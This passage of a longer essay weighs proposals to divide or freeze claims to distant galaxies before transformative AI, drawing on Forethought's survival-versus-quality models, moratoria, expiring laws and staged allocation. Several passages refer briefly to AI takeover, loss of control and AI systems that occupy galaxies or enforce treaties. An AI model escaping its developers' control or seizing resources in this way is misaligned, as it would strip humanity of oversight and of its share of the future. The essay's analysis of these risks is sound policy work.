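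These problems weaken an ordinary title deed more than a division that an AI enforces, as in Forethought's nightwatchman proposal. The owner of a share needs no army if people can build an AI that reliably carries out its instructions for millions of years, but if they can't, no agreement will help, whether they sign it in 2027 or 2047. Whether a division would last therefore depends largely on alignment. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 25% should reduce the value of any division by about a quarter, which is hardly a reason to give up on it. Lermen finds it hard to imagine any coherent goals for a superintelligence that would keep humanity around in recognisable form, and on that view a division is worth almost nothing.

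Alexander's scenario even gives a reason to act early. If AI faithfully follows whatever instructions people wrote before it became too powerful to correct, an agreement on shares has to be in those instructions by then.

### Survival times quality

MacAskill accepts that survival multiplies the value of what follows, and uses the same multiplication to argue for working on what follows. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), which he wrote with Trammell, approximates the expected value of the future as

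V = S × F

where S is the chance of getting through this century without an existential catastrophe and F is the expected value of the future if that happens. F is a fraction of the best feasible future, which MacAskill and Trammell define as one that is better than 99.99% of the ways they think things could go. A catastrophe is anything that leaves the future within 0.1% of zero on this scale.

Suppose survival (S) is 80% and quality (F) is 10%, so V is 0.08. One more percentage point of survival gives 0.81 × 0.10 = 0.081, a gain of 0.001. One more point of quality gives 0.80 × 0.11 = 0.088, a gain of 0.008, or eight times as much. In general, an extra point of quality adds S/F times as much to V as an extra point of survival.

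MacAskill also compares the gains from solving each problem completely. If survival became certain and quality stayed at 10%, the gain would be 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If quality became perfect and survival stayed at 80%, the gain would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising quality from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as removing all the risk of catastrophe. The first row of the table uses these numbers, the next three use other estimates from Forethought, and the last assumes that a surviving civilisation is likely to do very well.

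| Chance of survival | Quality if people survive | One point of quality, relative to one point of survival | Solving quality completely, relative to solving survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The result depends mostly on F. MacAskill thinks most futures fall far short of the best one, even those that would seem wonderful to people today. Someone with satiable values might disagree. If a long, peaceful future on Earth already provides 90% of what such a person cares about, a one-point gain in the chance of survival is worth slightly more than a one-point gain in F, and guaranteeing survival is worth more than twice as much as raising F to 100%. The 36-to-1 figure will therefore persuade only people who already think nearly all the value lies in how people use distant galaxies.

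F also has to be positive. In the discussion that Tremlett hosted, one participant thought the far future would on average contain more bad than good. If so, reducing the risk of extinction would only increase the harm. People who believe this should put even more weight on the quality of the future, though they would want to prevent suffering before considering how to divide the cosmos.

S and F may also rise and fall together. Forethought gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and F is 19%. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and F is only 1%. If somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 38/(38 + 2), or 95%, chance that they are in the badly run world, so the expected quality of the future they save is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%. An extra point of survival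 is then worth about a fifth of what the average F of 10% would suggest. But risk and quality could instead rise together. If running a mind takes surprisingly little computing power, AI may improve too fast for people to control, and each galaxy could also support far more good lives.

Forethought adds that if a pandemic killed every human, another species on Earth would more likely than not build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that remain. It also gives about even odds that aliens would settle this region of space if nothing from Earth did. These possibilities make some catastrophes less bad than they look. They lower the stakes of an AI takeover much less, because the AI could occupy the galaxies itself and keep everyone else out.

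### How much would a division add?

Supporters of a division can't automatically claim the factor of eight, because it applies to a point of quality, and a division doesn't necessarily add one. An agreement that follows the rivals' odds, like the 80/20 split described earlier, doesn't change either side's expected share, so on linear values it doesn't change F either.

On linear values, a division raises F only if it does something more, such as giving the better outlook a share larger than its odds of winning, preventing a wasteful scramble, or letting groups trade for the galaxies each can use best. The trade between Milky Way traditionalists and utilitarians in the previous section would do much of this.

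The multiplication also leaves out how much effort each point takes. With S at 80% and F at 10%, survival is still the better priority if an extra point of quality takes more than eight times as much effort as an extra point of survival. Forethought guesses that work on quality is 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so that the two roughly cancel. But with ranges this wide, the net effect could favor either one by a factor of ten. If solving quality matters 36 times as much as solving survival, the overall advantage of working on quality could be anywhere from about 4 to 360. If it matters only 1.9 times as much, the range runs from about 0.2 to 19, and the low end favors survival by a factor of about five.

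Governing space looks like one of the harder ways to improve the quality of the future. A company can fund alignment research or a country can stockpile protective equipment without anyone else's agreement, whereas rules for distant galaxies would need many governments to agree. Ordinary people also have little reason to demand such rules, and there is no demand for using other galaxies well comparable to the demand for preventing catastrophe. Forethought calculates from the value that US agencies place on a life that Americans would pay more than $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk that everyone in the country dies.

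Forethought's best reply is that work on preventing AI takeover looked just as hopeless a decade ago. There were almost no places to do it, and MacAskill and Trammell say they were very sceptical that anyone could make progress. Now there are dozens of organisations. That is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the people who worked on AI takeover early have since gained real AI systems to experiment on. Researchers who study how to divide galaxies can practise on asteroid mining rights, but these are a much poorer model of the problem. MacAskill and Trammell accept that if their case for quality fails, it will probably fail on tractability.

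### If the future will be divided anyway

Bostrom's rule would still be right if futures came in only two kinds, nearly worthless and nearly perfect. Then nobody could do much to improve a future in which people survived. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and argue that it is probably false. They split the effect of any action into two parts:

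Change in expected value = (Pₓ − P₀) × K₀ + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K is the value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript x stands for taking the action and 0 for doing nothing useful. The first term is the gain from a higher chance of survival, and the second is the gain from a better future if people survive.

In one example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also make every later century 5% worse by locking in authoritarian control. If the future is otherwise worth 1, the world government adds 0.01 by ensuring survival and subtracts 0.05 by making life worse, for a net loss of 0.04. Under Bostrom's rule, the world government is still the right choice.

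One possible defence of Dichotomy is that any civilisation good enough to survive gradually works out what is best and does it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid hearing the arguments. A second possible defence is that there is a limit to how good things can get, and any surviving civilisation comes close to it. But there seems to be no matching limit to how bad things can get, so futures could still differ enormously. A third is that the best use of a galaxy is thousands of times better than any other likely use, so anything less is worth almost nothing.

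Even then, the endowment might be divided among many groups. If a group that knows the best use holds 30% of the galaxies, the future is worth about 30% of its potential. A division can therefore make the future worth anything between nothing and its full potential, and whatever shifts the shares beforehand changes that value, even if it doesn't prevent a catastrophe.

Someone replying to *Against Maxipok* drew the opposite conclusion. If the endowment is divided among a vast number of groups, some will use their share well and others badly, and the total value will depend on the average, which would vary little and be hard to influence. The future would then be worth nothing if people died out before the division and a roughly fixed amount if they survived, so surviving until the division would matter most.

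The statistics support part of this, because dividing the future among many groups almost eliminates the role of luck. Suppose each of n groups gets an equal share and has an independent 10% chance of using it perfectly, and otherwise wastes it. The expected value is 10% of the maximum for any n, but the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9/n), which is 30 percentage points for one group, 3 for 100 groups and 0.03 for a million.

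Anything that affects all the groups together doesn't average out. If better moral education or better AI advisers raised each group's chance from 10% to 11%, the total would rise by a tenth whether there were two groups or a million. The groups probably wouldn't be independent, since many might rely on the same few AI systems. There may also be only a few groups. If the United States and China each took half, nothing would average out, as the reader acknowledged.

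The objection is stronger as advice about what to work on. If everyone alive gets an equal claim, winning one person over to better values changes how about one eight-billionth of the endowment is used, while a universal rule against torture applies to all of it. Anyone who expects a wide division should therefore care less about who gets which share and more about the common rules. But the objection depends on the division happening. If there is a real danger that one winner will take everything, someone has to bring the division about before anyone can take reassurance from its averages.

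Defenders of Bostrom have a simpler reply: he offered maxipok as a rule of thumb. Another reader of *Against Maxipok* quotes him as saying so and argues that a rule of thumb can't be false, only more or less useful than the alternatives. This reader suspects that most ways of permanently spoiling the future would destroy more than 90% of its value, and so would count as existential catastrophes. An even split of the galaxies between good and bad users is an exception, but a few exceptions don't make a rule of thumb useless. To replace it, critics would need to give people a better way to choose what to do.

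MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there. On AI, they suggest that no single country or company should dominate. They do not suggest dividing the galaxies soon, so one can reject Bostrom's rule without wanting an early division.

### Do the two causes compete for people and money?

Work on dividing up galaxies takes effort from safety only if the same people would otherwise have worked on safety. There are few hard numbers on this, but Forethought guesses that survival gets 10 to 100 times as much labour and money as quality, adjusted for how good the work is. That would mean one to ten people work on quality for every hundred on survival. Long-run space governance is one of several topics within quality, alongside the rights of digital minds, the values to give AI systems and better collective decision-making. If a fifth of the people working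 on quality work on space governance, there are 0.2 to 2 of them for every hundred on survival. Doubling their number by recruiting only from survival would shrink the survival workforce by 0.2% to 2%.

That is a small loss, but the people lost might be unusually valuable. Forethought says work on quality suits researchers with broad knowledge who can cope with a messy new field and understand how quickly AI might advance. Safety organisations want many of the same people. The survey of AI safety leaders reports broad agreement at the summit that a shortage of talent currently limits AI safety. One attendee particularly wanted more experienced people who could found and lead organisations. Such people could well be drawn to work on quality instead, because that field is almost empty.

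Money is less of a problem. Forethought says that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on AI takeover and pandemics, would not want to fund many of the topics related to the quality of the future. A donor who pays for research on dividing up galaxies is therefore not necessarily taking money from safety work. Forethought also advises many people to stay with existential risk if they would be much better at it, or to build up skills and savings until there is more useful work to do on the future's quality.

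Even Moorhouse, who works on space at Forethought, told readers who questioned him in April 2026 that he didn't think space governance should be the next big cause in effective altruism. He also agreed with a questioner that people shouldn't expect binding international treaties on space to hold. Some of his reasons for studying the subject have nothing to do with galaxies, such as data centres in orbit and using satellites to keep the peace. Such research may also help with safety.

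Polls of the community don't show much resentment. In the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, held in March 2025, participants voted on whether the next person or donor should reduce the chance of extinction or increase the value of futures in which "we" survive. The votes are hard to use because "we" meant intelligent life originating on Earth, so an AI that killed every human and built its own civilisation would not count as extinction. Most work on AI safety therefore fell under improving the future. At least one voter ignored the definition because he found it too far from the ordinary meaning of extinction.

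The reasons people gave are more useful than their votes. A participant named Buck thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable, and several others, including Tremlett himself, also doubted that anyone knew how to do it. Derek Shiller took the other side because few people were thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. Peter Wildeford questioned the choice itself, since much practical work on global risks addresses many threats at once. A Forum user called jackva went further and saw no clear benefit in settling the question, because few activities predictably help with only one of the two goals.

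The summit survey asked whether the field should put more or less effort into different areas, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Work on better futures scored +0.51. Work on the danger that a small group uses AI to seize power scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more of it. Work on misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14, mainly because of respondents who expect AI to automate most jobs later than 2032. Those who expect this by 2032 leaned towards more work on takeover.

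People who have devoted their careers to preventing catastrophe didn't seem to regard work on the quality of the future as a distraction. But "better futures" covers much more than space, and none of these scores is about dividing galaxies. Critics also pointed out that the organisers had invited people from one part of the field and had circulated memos before the meeting, some of which argued for more work on human takeovers. Respondents may also have read the question differently. Some seem to have considered which topics should grow, and others which topics should lose funding to another.

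### What officials have time for

Research takes up a few careers, but a campaign would also need the attention of politicians, who already have plenty of AI policy to consider. In a survey of 111 national security professionals, most of them with experience of AI policy, 61% thought the risk of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed the most they would accept to keep pushing for American leadership in AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published the survey in September 2026 as *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. One respondent complained that there were few or no legal frameworks for using AI.

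Another respondent expected rapid development and deployment to keep taking priority over safety unless someone produced a clear assessment of the risks. If officials still lack basic rules for existing AI, it will be hard to get a treaty on dividing other galaxies onto their agenda.

One reader of the debate about Trammell and Patel's essay said that some safety advocates shut down arguments about who gets what share of the future because they distract from the warning that AI is dangerous. The reader thought this was a mistake, because many voters who are unmoved by warnings about machines killing people might still object to a few rich people taking nearly the whole universe, and that could win more support for stopping dangerous AI. Nobody has tested whether it would, and it could just as easily lead people to demand a larger share for themselves.

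Supporters of a division also have reason to want slower AI development, because it would leave more time to agree on one, provided that no rival pulled far ahead in the meantime. A supporter who gets half an hour with a senator might do better to argue for slowing AI development than for a division.

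## The case for waiting until more is known

People can support a division and still think it is too early to sign an agreement. Decisions about distant galaxies can be delayed, as Ord's estimates show. Few people today would want to live under rules for 10 billion galaxies written in 1900, and people in 2126 may feel the same about rules written in 2026.

### Leaving the moral questions to better-informed successors

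In *AI 2040*, advanced AI helps work out exactly what the ban on torture and slavery covers, which involves hard questions such as which experiences are bad for the being that has them. A reader asked why the delegates in the scenario stop there. An AI that could answer those questions could probably answer most other moral questions with slightly more time. The delegates could ask it what the ideal civilisation would look like, given humanity as the starting point, and negotiate the treaty afterwards.

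The AI Futures Project mostly agreed. According to Astral Codex Ten, the superintelligences in the scenario already solve whatever philosophical problems can be solved before they help governments decide about the stars.

The open questions affect who gets what. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill asks whether future generations and digital people should have shares, what to do about people who don't value distant star systems, and how many systems to leave as nature reserves. He says he has no good answers. He also expects almost all future beings to be digital. If he is right and digital minds matter morally, a treaty that gave equal shares to the 8 billion humans alive today would leave out nearly everyone who will ever live.

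People might also come to regret an early deal. Some may have made a sound decision that turned out badly, like someone who insures a house that never burns down. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives more weight to people who later realise that their reasoning was poor from the start. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most tasks.) The paper compares such people to children, whom the law stops from taking on debt or getting tattoos because they may not appreciate what they are giving up. For example, a man who can't imagine wanting a galaxy might sell his for little, then think of many good uses for it a century later.

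All this assumes that the advisers will be good at philosophy. AI Futures Project told the same reader that this skill may be very difficult to produce and may not come by default, and that it wished it had thought about the problem more carefully. Its scenario relies on many people having years to work on the problem with AI of about human ability. Philosophy is harder to train for than mathematics because a computer can check a proof, but there is no comparable way to check an argument about what makes a life good. An AI that learned from human approval might just get better at producing arguments people like.

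Even a wise AI might not persuade many people. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy as the way to govern the far future, imagine a superintelligence that does millions of years' worth of reflection in an hour and reaches conclusions very different from what people believe. Either somebody forces society to obey it, or it has to argue its case like anyone else and may fail. If it fails, the delegates would resume their negotiations with much the same disagreements as before.

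Waiting also rules out some deals about morality itself, because they work only while the answer is unknown. In an example from Forethought, Ava and Ben each expect to have 50 units of resources. There is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is true, and Ava thinks each unit does 100 times as much good if it is. Ben doesn't care which theory is true. He promises her all 50 of his units if the theory is true, and she promises him 6 of hers if it is false. Ben then expects 0.9 × 56 = 50.4 units instead of 50. The good Ava expects to do rises from 0.1 × 100 × 50 + 0.9 × 50 = 545 to 0.1 × 100 × 100 + 0.9 × 44 = 1,039.6.

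Once the two sides know the answer to the moral question, one of them has no reason to agree. They could sign an agreement now that names a future, better-informed AI model as the judge of that question, but both would have to trust that model's philosophy.

### Entrenching today's wealth and regimes

A critic of the *AI 2040* epilogue argues that an unequal division would let some people live far longer than others. A bigger mansion soon adds little to anyone's life, but a mind that runs on a computer needs energy for every year it exists. The owner of 1,000 galaxies could therefore live about 1,000 times as long as the owner of one. If people can buy and sell their claims, the distribution of wealth in the decade when advanced AI arrived would permanently help determine who dies first. The owner of one galaxy would still have around 100 billion stars to live on, so this matters most to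 people who would always want more years.

Later generations might also agree to a more equal split. Someone replying to the critic pointed out that people now defend inequality because it rewards hard work and talent, or because markets need it, and that some oppose redistribution because they hope to become rich. If AI does nearly all the work, none of these reasons will matter much. An equal division has no political chance in 2026 but could be popular after the transition, if voters still have power by then.

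Another reader of the scenario worried in August 2026 about giving an autocracy a permanent share. Suppose China received part of the cosmic endowment in proportion to its population and could do whatever it wanted there. A dictator might then have arbitrary power over some 10⁵² future people, and the treaty would protect him. Regimes without such protection do end. If the superpowers had signed a similar treaty in 1985, it would have reserved a large share for the Soviet Union, which dissolved in 1991. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists both AGI-enforced institutions and widespread space settlement among the events that could have extremely persistent effects, and an enforceable division would involve both at once.

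Goldstein and Salib are much less worried about who owns resources first. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to whoever values them most, an owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent substitutes, and a democracy can break up a firm that becomes too powerful. Goldstein and Salib prefer clear, medium-sized property holdings to common ownership or tiny equal shares, even if the holdings go to whoever arrives first.

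The comparison with oil is weak on the most important points. The American government could break up Standard Oil in 1911 because it was stronger than the company, but there might be nobody stronger than the owner of most of the stars. Inventors can replace one fuel with another, but not energy and matter in general. A digital owner might also never die, unlike Rockefeller.

A treaty that divides the galaxies according to each side's chance of winning them all wouldn't give the autocracy more galaxies on average than it would get without one. If the autocracy's chance is 20%, the treaty guarantees that some people will live under the regime, but prevents it from ruling everyone. Someone who fears total domination should want the treaty, while someone who can't accept even one permanent tyranny might prefer the 80% chance of having none. Giving the claims to individual citizens, with a right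 to leave, would help if the government respected those terms, but a dictator might refuse to sign them.

Delay also tends to benefit whoever is ahead. In Forethought's model of a contest between two powers, the winner controls 10,000 units of resources and the loser falls back to 1. Both sides value each tenfold increase equally, whether from 10 units to 100 or from 100 to 1,000. A side with probability p of winning will therefore accept any guaranteed amount above 10^(4p) units.

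Suppose the odds are 80/20 and the sides evenly divide whatever is left after these minimums. The leader needs 1,585 units and the rival about 6, which leaves 8,409, so the leader gets about 58% of the total and the rival 42%. If they wait, and the odds are equally likely to become 70/30 or 90/10, the leader gets 61% on average and the rival 39%. The leader gains even though the odds are as likely to move against it as in its favour. The rival could offer better terms for an early signature, and Forethought thinks both should then prefer to sign early, but those better terms would come out of the rival's share.

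Anyone who objects to fixing the present balance of power also has to consider the balance that would replace it. In 2026 several countries and companies still have some influence over how advanced AI turns out. If one of them pulls far ahead, an agreement signed afterwards could divide the future far more unequally than one signed today.

### Promises that a winner could break

A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the same research, objects that powerful parties often break earlier deals. Forethought acknowledges the problem. States keep treaties partly because they fear sanctions and a bad reputation, but a country that could take nearly everything by breaking its word would have little reason to fear either.

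Private promises may also be hard to enforce. Courts in most common-law countries generally won't enforce an assignment of income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. So if a government might one day give every citizen a certificate for a fraction of a star, citizens couldn't reliably sign theirs away in advance. They could promise money they already have, but it might be worth very little compared with the stars.

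Countries might be able to remove the incentive to break an agreement. They could grow at the same pace, so that neither gets far enough ahead to win by cheating, and respond to small breaches before they become large. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 relied on similar reasoning when it restricted defences against nuclear missiles, which kept each side vulnerable to retaliation. With advanced AI, a country could hand over some of its weapons to an AI system that would punish that country's own government for cheating, or both countries could build a joint force under AI control. But each side would need to see what the other was doing, and the decisive technology might be easy to hide. Forethought is unsure that any of this would work but is more hopeful than not.

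A promise that may be broken can still be worth having. In the earlier 80/20 example, the rival's position is worth 0.20 without an agreement and about 0.447 with a guaranteed fifth of the endowment. Suppose each side has probability q of keeping its promise if it wins. A rival that signs and keeps competing can expect 0.447q + 0.20(1 − q), which is better than 0.20 for any q above zero. A rival that signs and stops competing can expect only 0.447q, which is better than 0.20 only if q is above about 45%. Countries could sensibly sign a division they don't much trust, but they would be unwise to stop competing because of it. That limits what an early promise can achieve, since part of the appeal of a division is that it would end a wasteful contest.

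Promises may also influence the winner even if no one can enforce them. A proposal can become the starting point for later talks, as some supporters of early drafts hope. A public promise could have a stronger effect because someone would have to decide to break it, and officials or an AI trained to follow the law might refuse to help.

The claim that an early division would entrench injustice is in some tension with the claim that it couldn't bind anyone. If the winner can ignore the agreement, it can ignore an unfair one too, so signing does less harm. The most worrying possibility is an agreement that binds only the weak or honest, while the strongest party leaves whenever it likes. Goldstein and Salib, by contrast, point out that people already commit themselves for shorter or longer periods through contracts, elections and laws, and they see no clear reason why bargainers would prefer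 a very long deal backed by AI.

### Delaying large claims

If permanent shares are too risky, countries could agree for now that nobody may take very much. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests several forms for such a moratorium. Governments could ban anyone from owning or using more than a certain quantity of space resources, or require many countries to approve it first. They could also settle for a norm or a non-binding agreement like the Artemis Accords, the American-led principles for exploring the Moon and beyond. The limits might apply to launches, to resources within the solar system, or only to what lies outside it.

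The limits within the solar system matter most in the near term. Because so little of the Sun's output reaches Earth, a country that agreed to leave space resources alone would cap its growth at a level about a billion times lower than it could otherwise reach. That would make it harder for anyone to turn a brief technological lead into permanent dominance. It would also slow the visible part of the transition, since mines and solar collectors in space are harder to hide than better software.

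MacAskill adds that the rules could take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's or the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI very rapidly speeds up its own development. This could make the rules easier to accept, because they would cost today's satellite companies nothing.

The 1% figure needs a careful definition. The space economy was worth about $600 billion in 2024 by broad counts, or around half a percent of world output, but those counts include satellite television, navigation devices and government budgets. A boom in satellite broadband could push the total past 1% and trigger rules meant for the dismantling of planets. The amount of energy collected or material mined in space would be a better measure of the danger.

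Governments would also have to write the rules before the trigger, because negotiations that began only then would probably be too late. The space economy would need log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings to grow from 1% of the Earth's economy to 100%. That would take nearly seven years if it doubled every year and under seven months if it doubled every month.

MacAskill's most modest suggestion is a clause in the next space law or treaty that would make travel beyond the solar system, or claims to anything there, conditional on international agreement. Alternatively, the clause could allow such travel only if inspectors verified that the purpose was scientific. He thinks such a clause could pass without much opposition. Small wording choices can matter later, and his example is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies" even though the other bodies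 hold vastly more resources.

A clause about other stars would be easy to adopt because hardly anyone expects it to affect them, but a government that came to care about it might withdraw. Compliance would also be hard to verify. Armstrong and Sandberg imagined a self-copying payload of 30 grams, which someone could hide in an ordinary scientific probe. The clause would not stop one country from seizing the Sun's energy first and then deciding about the other stars by itself.

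Goldstein and Salib object more generally to postponing big changes. They criticise the "long reflection", Ord and MacAskill's proposal that humanity spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out its values before doing anything irreversible. Even at 3% growth a year, an economy becomes about 370 times larger in 200 years. Goldstein and Salib suspect that a society could prepare for such change only by preventing it, and wonder whether preventing it would require bans on AI development and space settlement.

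A moratorium on space claims would interfere with growth much less, at least at ordinary speeds. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth. Energy use could grow about 8,500-fold before it exceeded that, which would take roughly 300 years at 3% a year. If energy use doubled every year, however, it would reach the limit in 13 years. The moratorium would therefore soon restrict growth in the explosive scenario that makes people want it.

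Politics gives little reason for confidence that the world will wait. The Belfer Center's *Governing Outer Space* (2025) says that cooperation on space has withered since the original space race, even as launches and military use have increased. The United States takes a permissive view of private companies extracting space resources. MacAskill himself thinks it likely that the world won't choose to delay and that whoever seizes resources first will keep them.

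Even a successful moratorium might not last long. Astral Codex Ten points out that the American–Russian nuclear arms treaties START and New START held for a few decades before the last expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. *AI 2040* therefore aims to finish its work on AI within a decade or two. A moratorium of that length might allow time to get better AI advice, but it would be much too short for centuries of reflection.

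### Laws that expire

Because a moratorium could itself become a lock-in, MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. They might expire after 20 years, or after a set amount of computation, which would track how much thinking had happened since the law began.

Thomas Jefferson defended a similar rule in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He wrote that "the earth belongs always to the living generation", and that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. He took the number from mortality tables, which implied that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in a little under 19 years, by which time the majority that had agreed to the law would no longer exist.

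Advanced AI could upset this calculation. If medicine stopped people from ageing, the original majority might never disappear, and if digital people could copy themselves, a new majority might appear within a week. Measuring time in computation would suit digital people better, but whoever ran the most computers could then make a law expire early. Madison replied to Jefferson that under his rule property rights would lapse along with the laws behind them, and he expected violent struggles between people who wanted to restore the old arrangement and people who wanted to change it. The United States never adopted the rule.

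MacAskill's more practical precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began in 1964 under interim agreements. Negotiations over permanent ones started in 1969, and the new agreements came into force in 1973. According to MacAskill, the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. Those countries had reason to want another chance to bargain, because the American company Comsat began with 61% of the organisation and the interim terms guaranteed it more than half. The permanent agreements capped each member's share of the votes on the governing board at 40%.

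Intelsat's renegotiation took power from its strongest member, the United States, but Forethought expects renegotiating a division of space resources to do the opposite. If one side has pulled ahead by the time an agreement expires, the new terms will favor it. Both sides will know this beforehand, so they may race for a better bargaining position as the date approaches, and the agreement could collapse early. The United States wanted Intelsat's other members because a global telephone network is useful only if people in other countries connect to it. A country able to settle galaxies by itself wouldn't need partners in the same way.

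Forethought still sees value in time-limited agreements. People sign more readily when they know they can correct a mistake, and the Antarctic Treaty may have been feasible partly because it provided for a review after 30 years. An agreement could initially cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years. For private deals, Forethought suggests the parties could let a later AI model cancel the contract if it concludes that the reasoning behind it was poor.

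Expiry is a bigger problem for a moratorium than for most laws, because anyone may start claiming once it lapses. Whoever expects to win a scramble could refuse to renew it. If the moratorium instead continued until every party agreed on a replacement, any country that liked the delay could block settlement forever. A possible compromise is to let each party claim a small fixed amount when the moratorium expires and keep the rest off limits. But that would already be a partial division, so the parties would have to negotiate at least some shares from the start.

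The nightwatchman proposal raises a similar problem on a larger scale, and Forethought accepts that it would be a lock-in. Rules that are too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral progress, while rules that are too easy to change would let a dangerous group rewrite them. The AIs could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had carried the galaxies too far apart to affect one another, but that is many billions of years away, so the lock-in would be temporary only in a very loose sense.

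### Handing out the endowment in stages

People could divide a little now and more later instead of delaying everything. AI Futures Project's supplement mentions giving out a tenth of space resources now, a tenth in a century, a tenth in a millennium, and so on. Each generation would get a turn, and later rounds could correct earlier mistakes.

The critic of the epilogue prefers to divide the cosmos in stages, by distance. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now, even if political reality meant dividing it according to existing wealth. A competition or civic process would later assign the shell between 1,000 and 2,000 light years, and then each shell beyond it in turn.

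Dividing a tenth of the endowment would give away about a billion galaxies at once. Dividing everything within 1,000 light years would give away roughly 10 million stars, out of some 10²¹ within reach, or about one in 100 trillion. Someone who worries about entrenching today's wealth should therefore much prefer the plan based on distance. But that plan would still hand out the stars that people can reach first, and their owners would have a head start on the next shell.

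The timing would also need care. If each interval in the first plan is ten times as long as the one before, the last tenth becomes available only after 10 billion years. At the rate Ord gives, most of the reachable region would be out of reach by then. With the shells, a ship travelling at nearly the speed of light could cross each shell in about 1,000 years, so new rounds would have to keep up with the fastest ships, or somebody would have to hold the ships back.

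One reader objected that people could win later rounds by multiplying. If each round gives equal shares to everyone alive, a person who makes 8 billion loyal digital copies before the next round can double the number of claimants and take half of what is on offer. Making that many copies would take 33 years at one doubling a year, well within the first century. Ordinary reproduction would eventually have the same effect. A group that doubles every 25 years grows 16-fold in a century and about a trillionfold in a millennium. The group's children might not share its aims, but parents with access to advanced AI might find ways to ensure that they do.

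The critic replied that the rules could treat all the copies of a person as one claimant, and could forbid people to force their values on their children. Goldstein and Salib discuss a similar problem with voting, where whoever could afford the most computers might win an election by making voters. They suggest denying votes to AIs that merely carry out someone's wishes, capping AIs' total share of votes, or limiting how fast AIs can reproduce. Any of these might work for shares of space too, but somebody would have to decide whether a copy that has lived apart for 500 years has become a separate person.

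A simpler fix is to give each person alive today a fixed claim in every round and let them divide it among their descendants. This would remove the reward for multiplying that comes from counting heads, because 8 billion copies would have to share one claim. But the claims would pass down through families, so people in 3026 would inherit positions assigned in 2026, which staged allocation was supposed to avoid.

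Private deals could also be made in stages. Forethought suggests that nobody should be able to commit more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim early on. A person who made a terrible bargain would keep at least 90%, and people who wanted to insure or trade could still do so within that limit. This doesn't reward anyone for multiplying, but it assumes that people have claims in the first place.

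### Is a moratorium premature as well?

A moratorium requires much less knowledge than a division. Its supporters can leave open whether digital people should own galaxies and how much land to leave wild, as long as they agree that whoever gets there first shouldn't settle these questions alone. Most of the worries about moral ignorance and entrenched wealth therefore count in favour of a moratorium. But it isn't neutral, because people who think that early settlement would protect humanity from extinction, or that markets would sort out ownership, would see it as a serious mistake.

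A moratorium is no better than a division at binding a winner. In some ways the temptation to cheat is greater, because the whole endowment is still unclaimed, whereas a country that breaks a division may have to take galaxies from owners who can defend them. Large-scale cheating would at least be easy to notice, since astronomers would see a swarm of solar collectors growing around the Sun, and a rival might still have time to respond. But a few small probes could leave unnoticed.

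A moratorium would also need advocates well before the transition. MacAskill expects people to realise that widespread settlement is coming perhaps only a few years before it begins. Intelsat took nine years to get from interim to permanent agreements on a much smaller matter, telephone calls and television. MacAskill suggests starting with experts in space law, a fairly small community, and with rules for small claims that would still make sense for very large ones. For example, governments could clarify which private uses of space resources violate the Outer Space Treaty.

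Advocates of a moratorium and advocates of a division would therefore approach many of the same officials, and both would have to explain why distant stars might soon matter. The moratorium would be a smaller request, since adding a clause to a law that officials are already drafting takes less effort than negotiating a new treaty. But if it is too early to raise the subject at all, it is too early for both proposals. Only the objection that nobody knows enough to assign shares applies mainly to a division.

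A moratorium could also leave the galaxies to whoever wins on Earth. Suppose two powers have equal chances of dominance when they sign it, but one has a 99% chance when it ends. Even if both kept to the agreement, only about 2% of the endowment would then be left to bargain over under the square-root assumption used earlier, compared with half at the start. To prevent this, the moratorium would need to include limits on AI that keep the powers roughly level, as in *AI 2040*, or a promise that each party will get some minimum share when it ends. Even a 1% share for the weaker side would be 100 million galaxies.

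## Does talk of dividing galaxies cost its advocates credibility?

To get either a division or a moratorium, somebody has to bring up distant galaxies with officials who have probably never thought about them. Many of the people who might do this also warn about nearer dangers, such as AI that escapes its developers' control. An official who finds the talk of galaxies absurd may then take those warnings less seriously.

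### How one strange claim could discredit another

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, describe a simple model of this process by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann. A listener assumes that a speaker is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and might as well be tossing a coin. If r is the listener's trust in the speaker and h is how likely the listener found a claim before hearing it, then trust after hearing the claim is

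r × h / (r × h + (1 − r) × ½)

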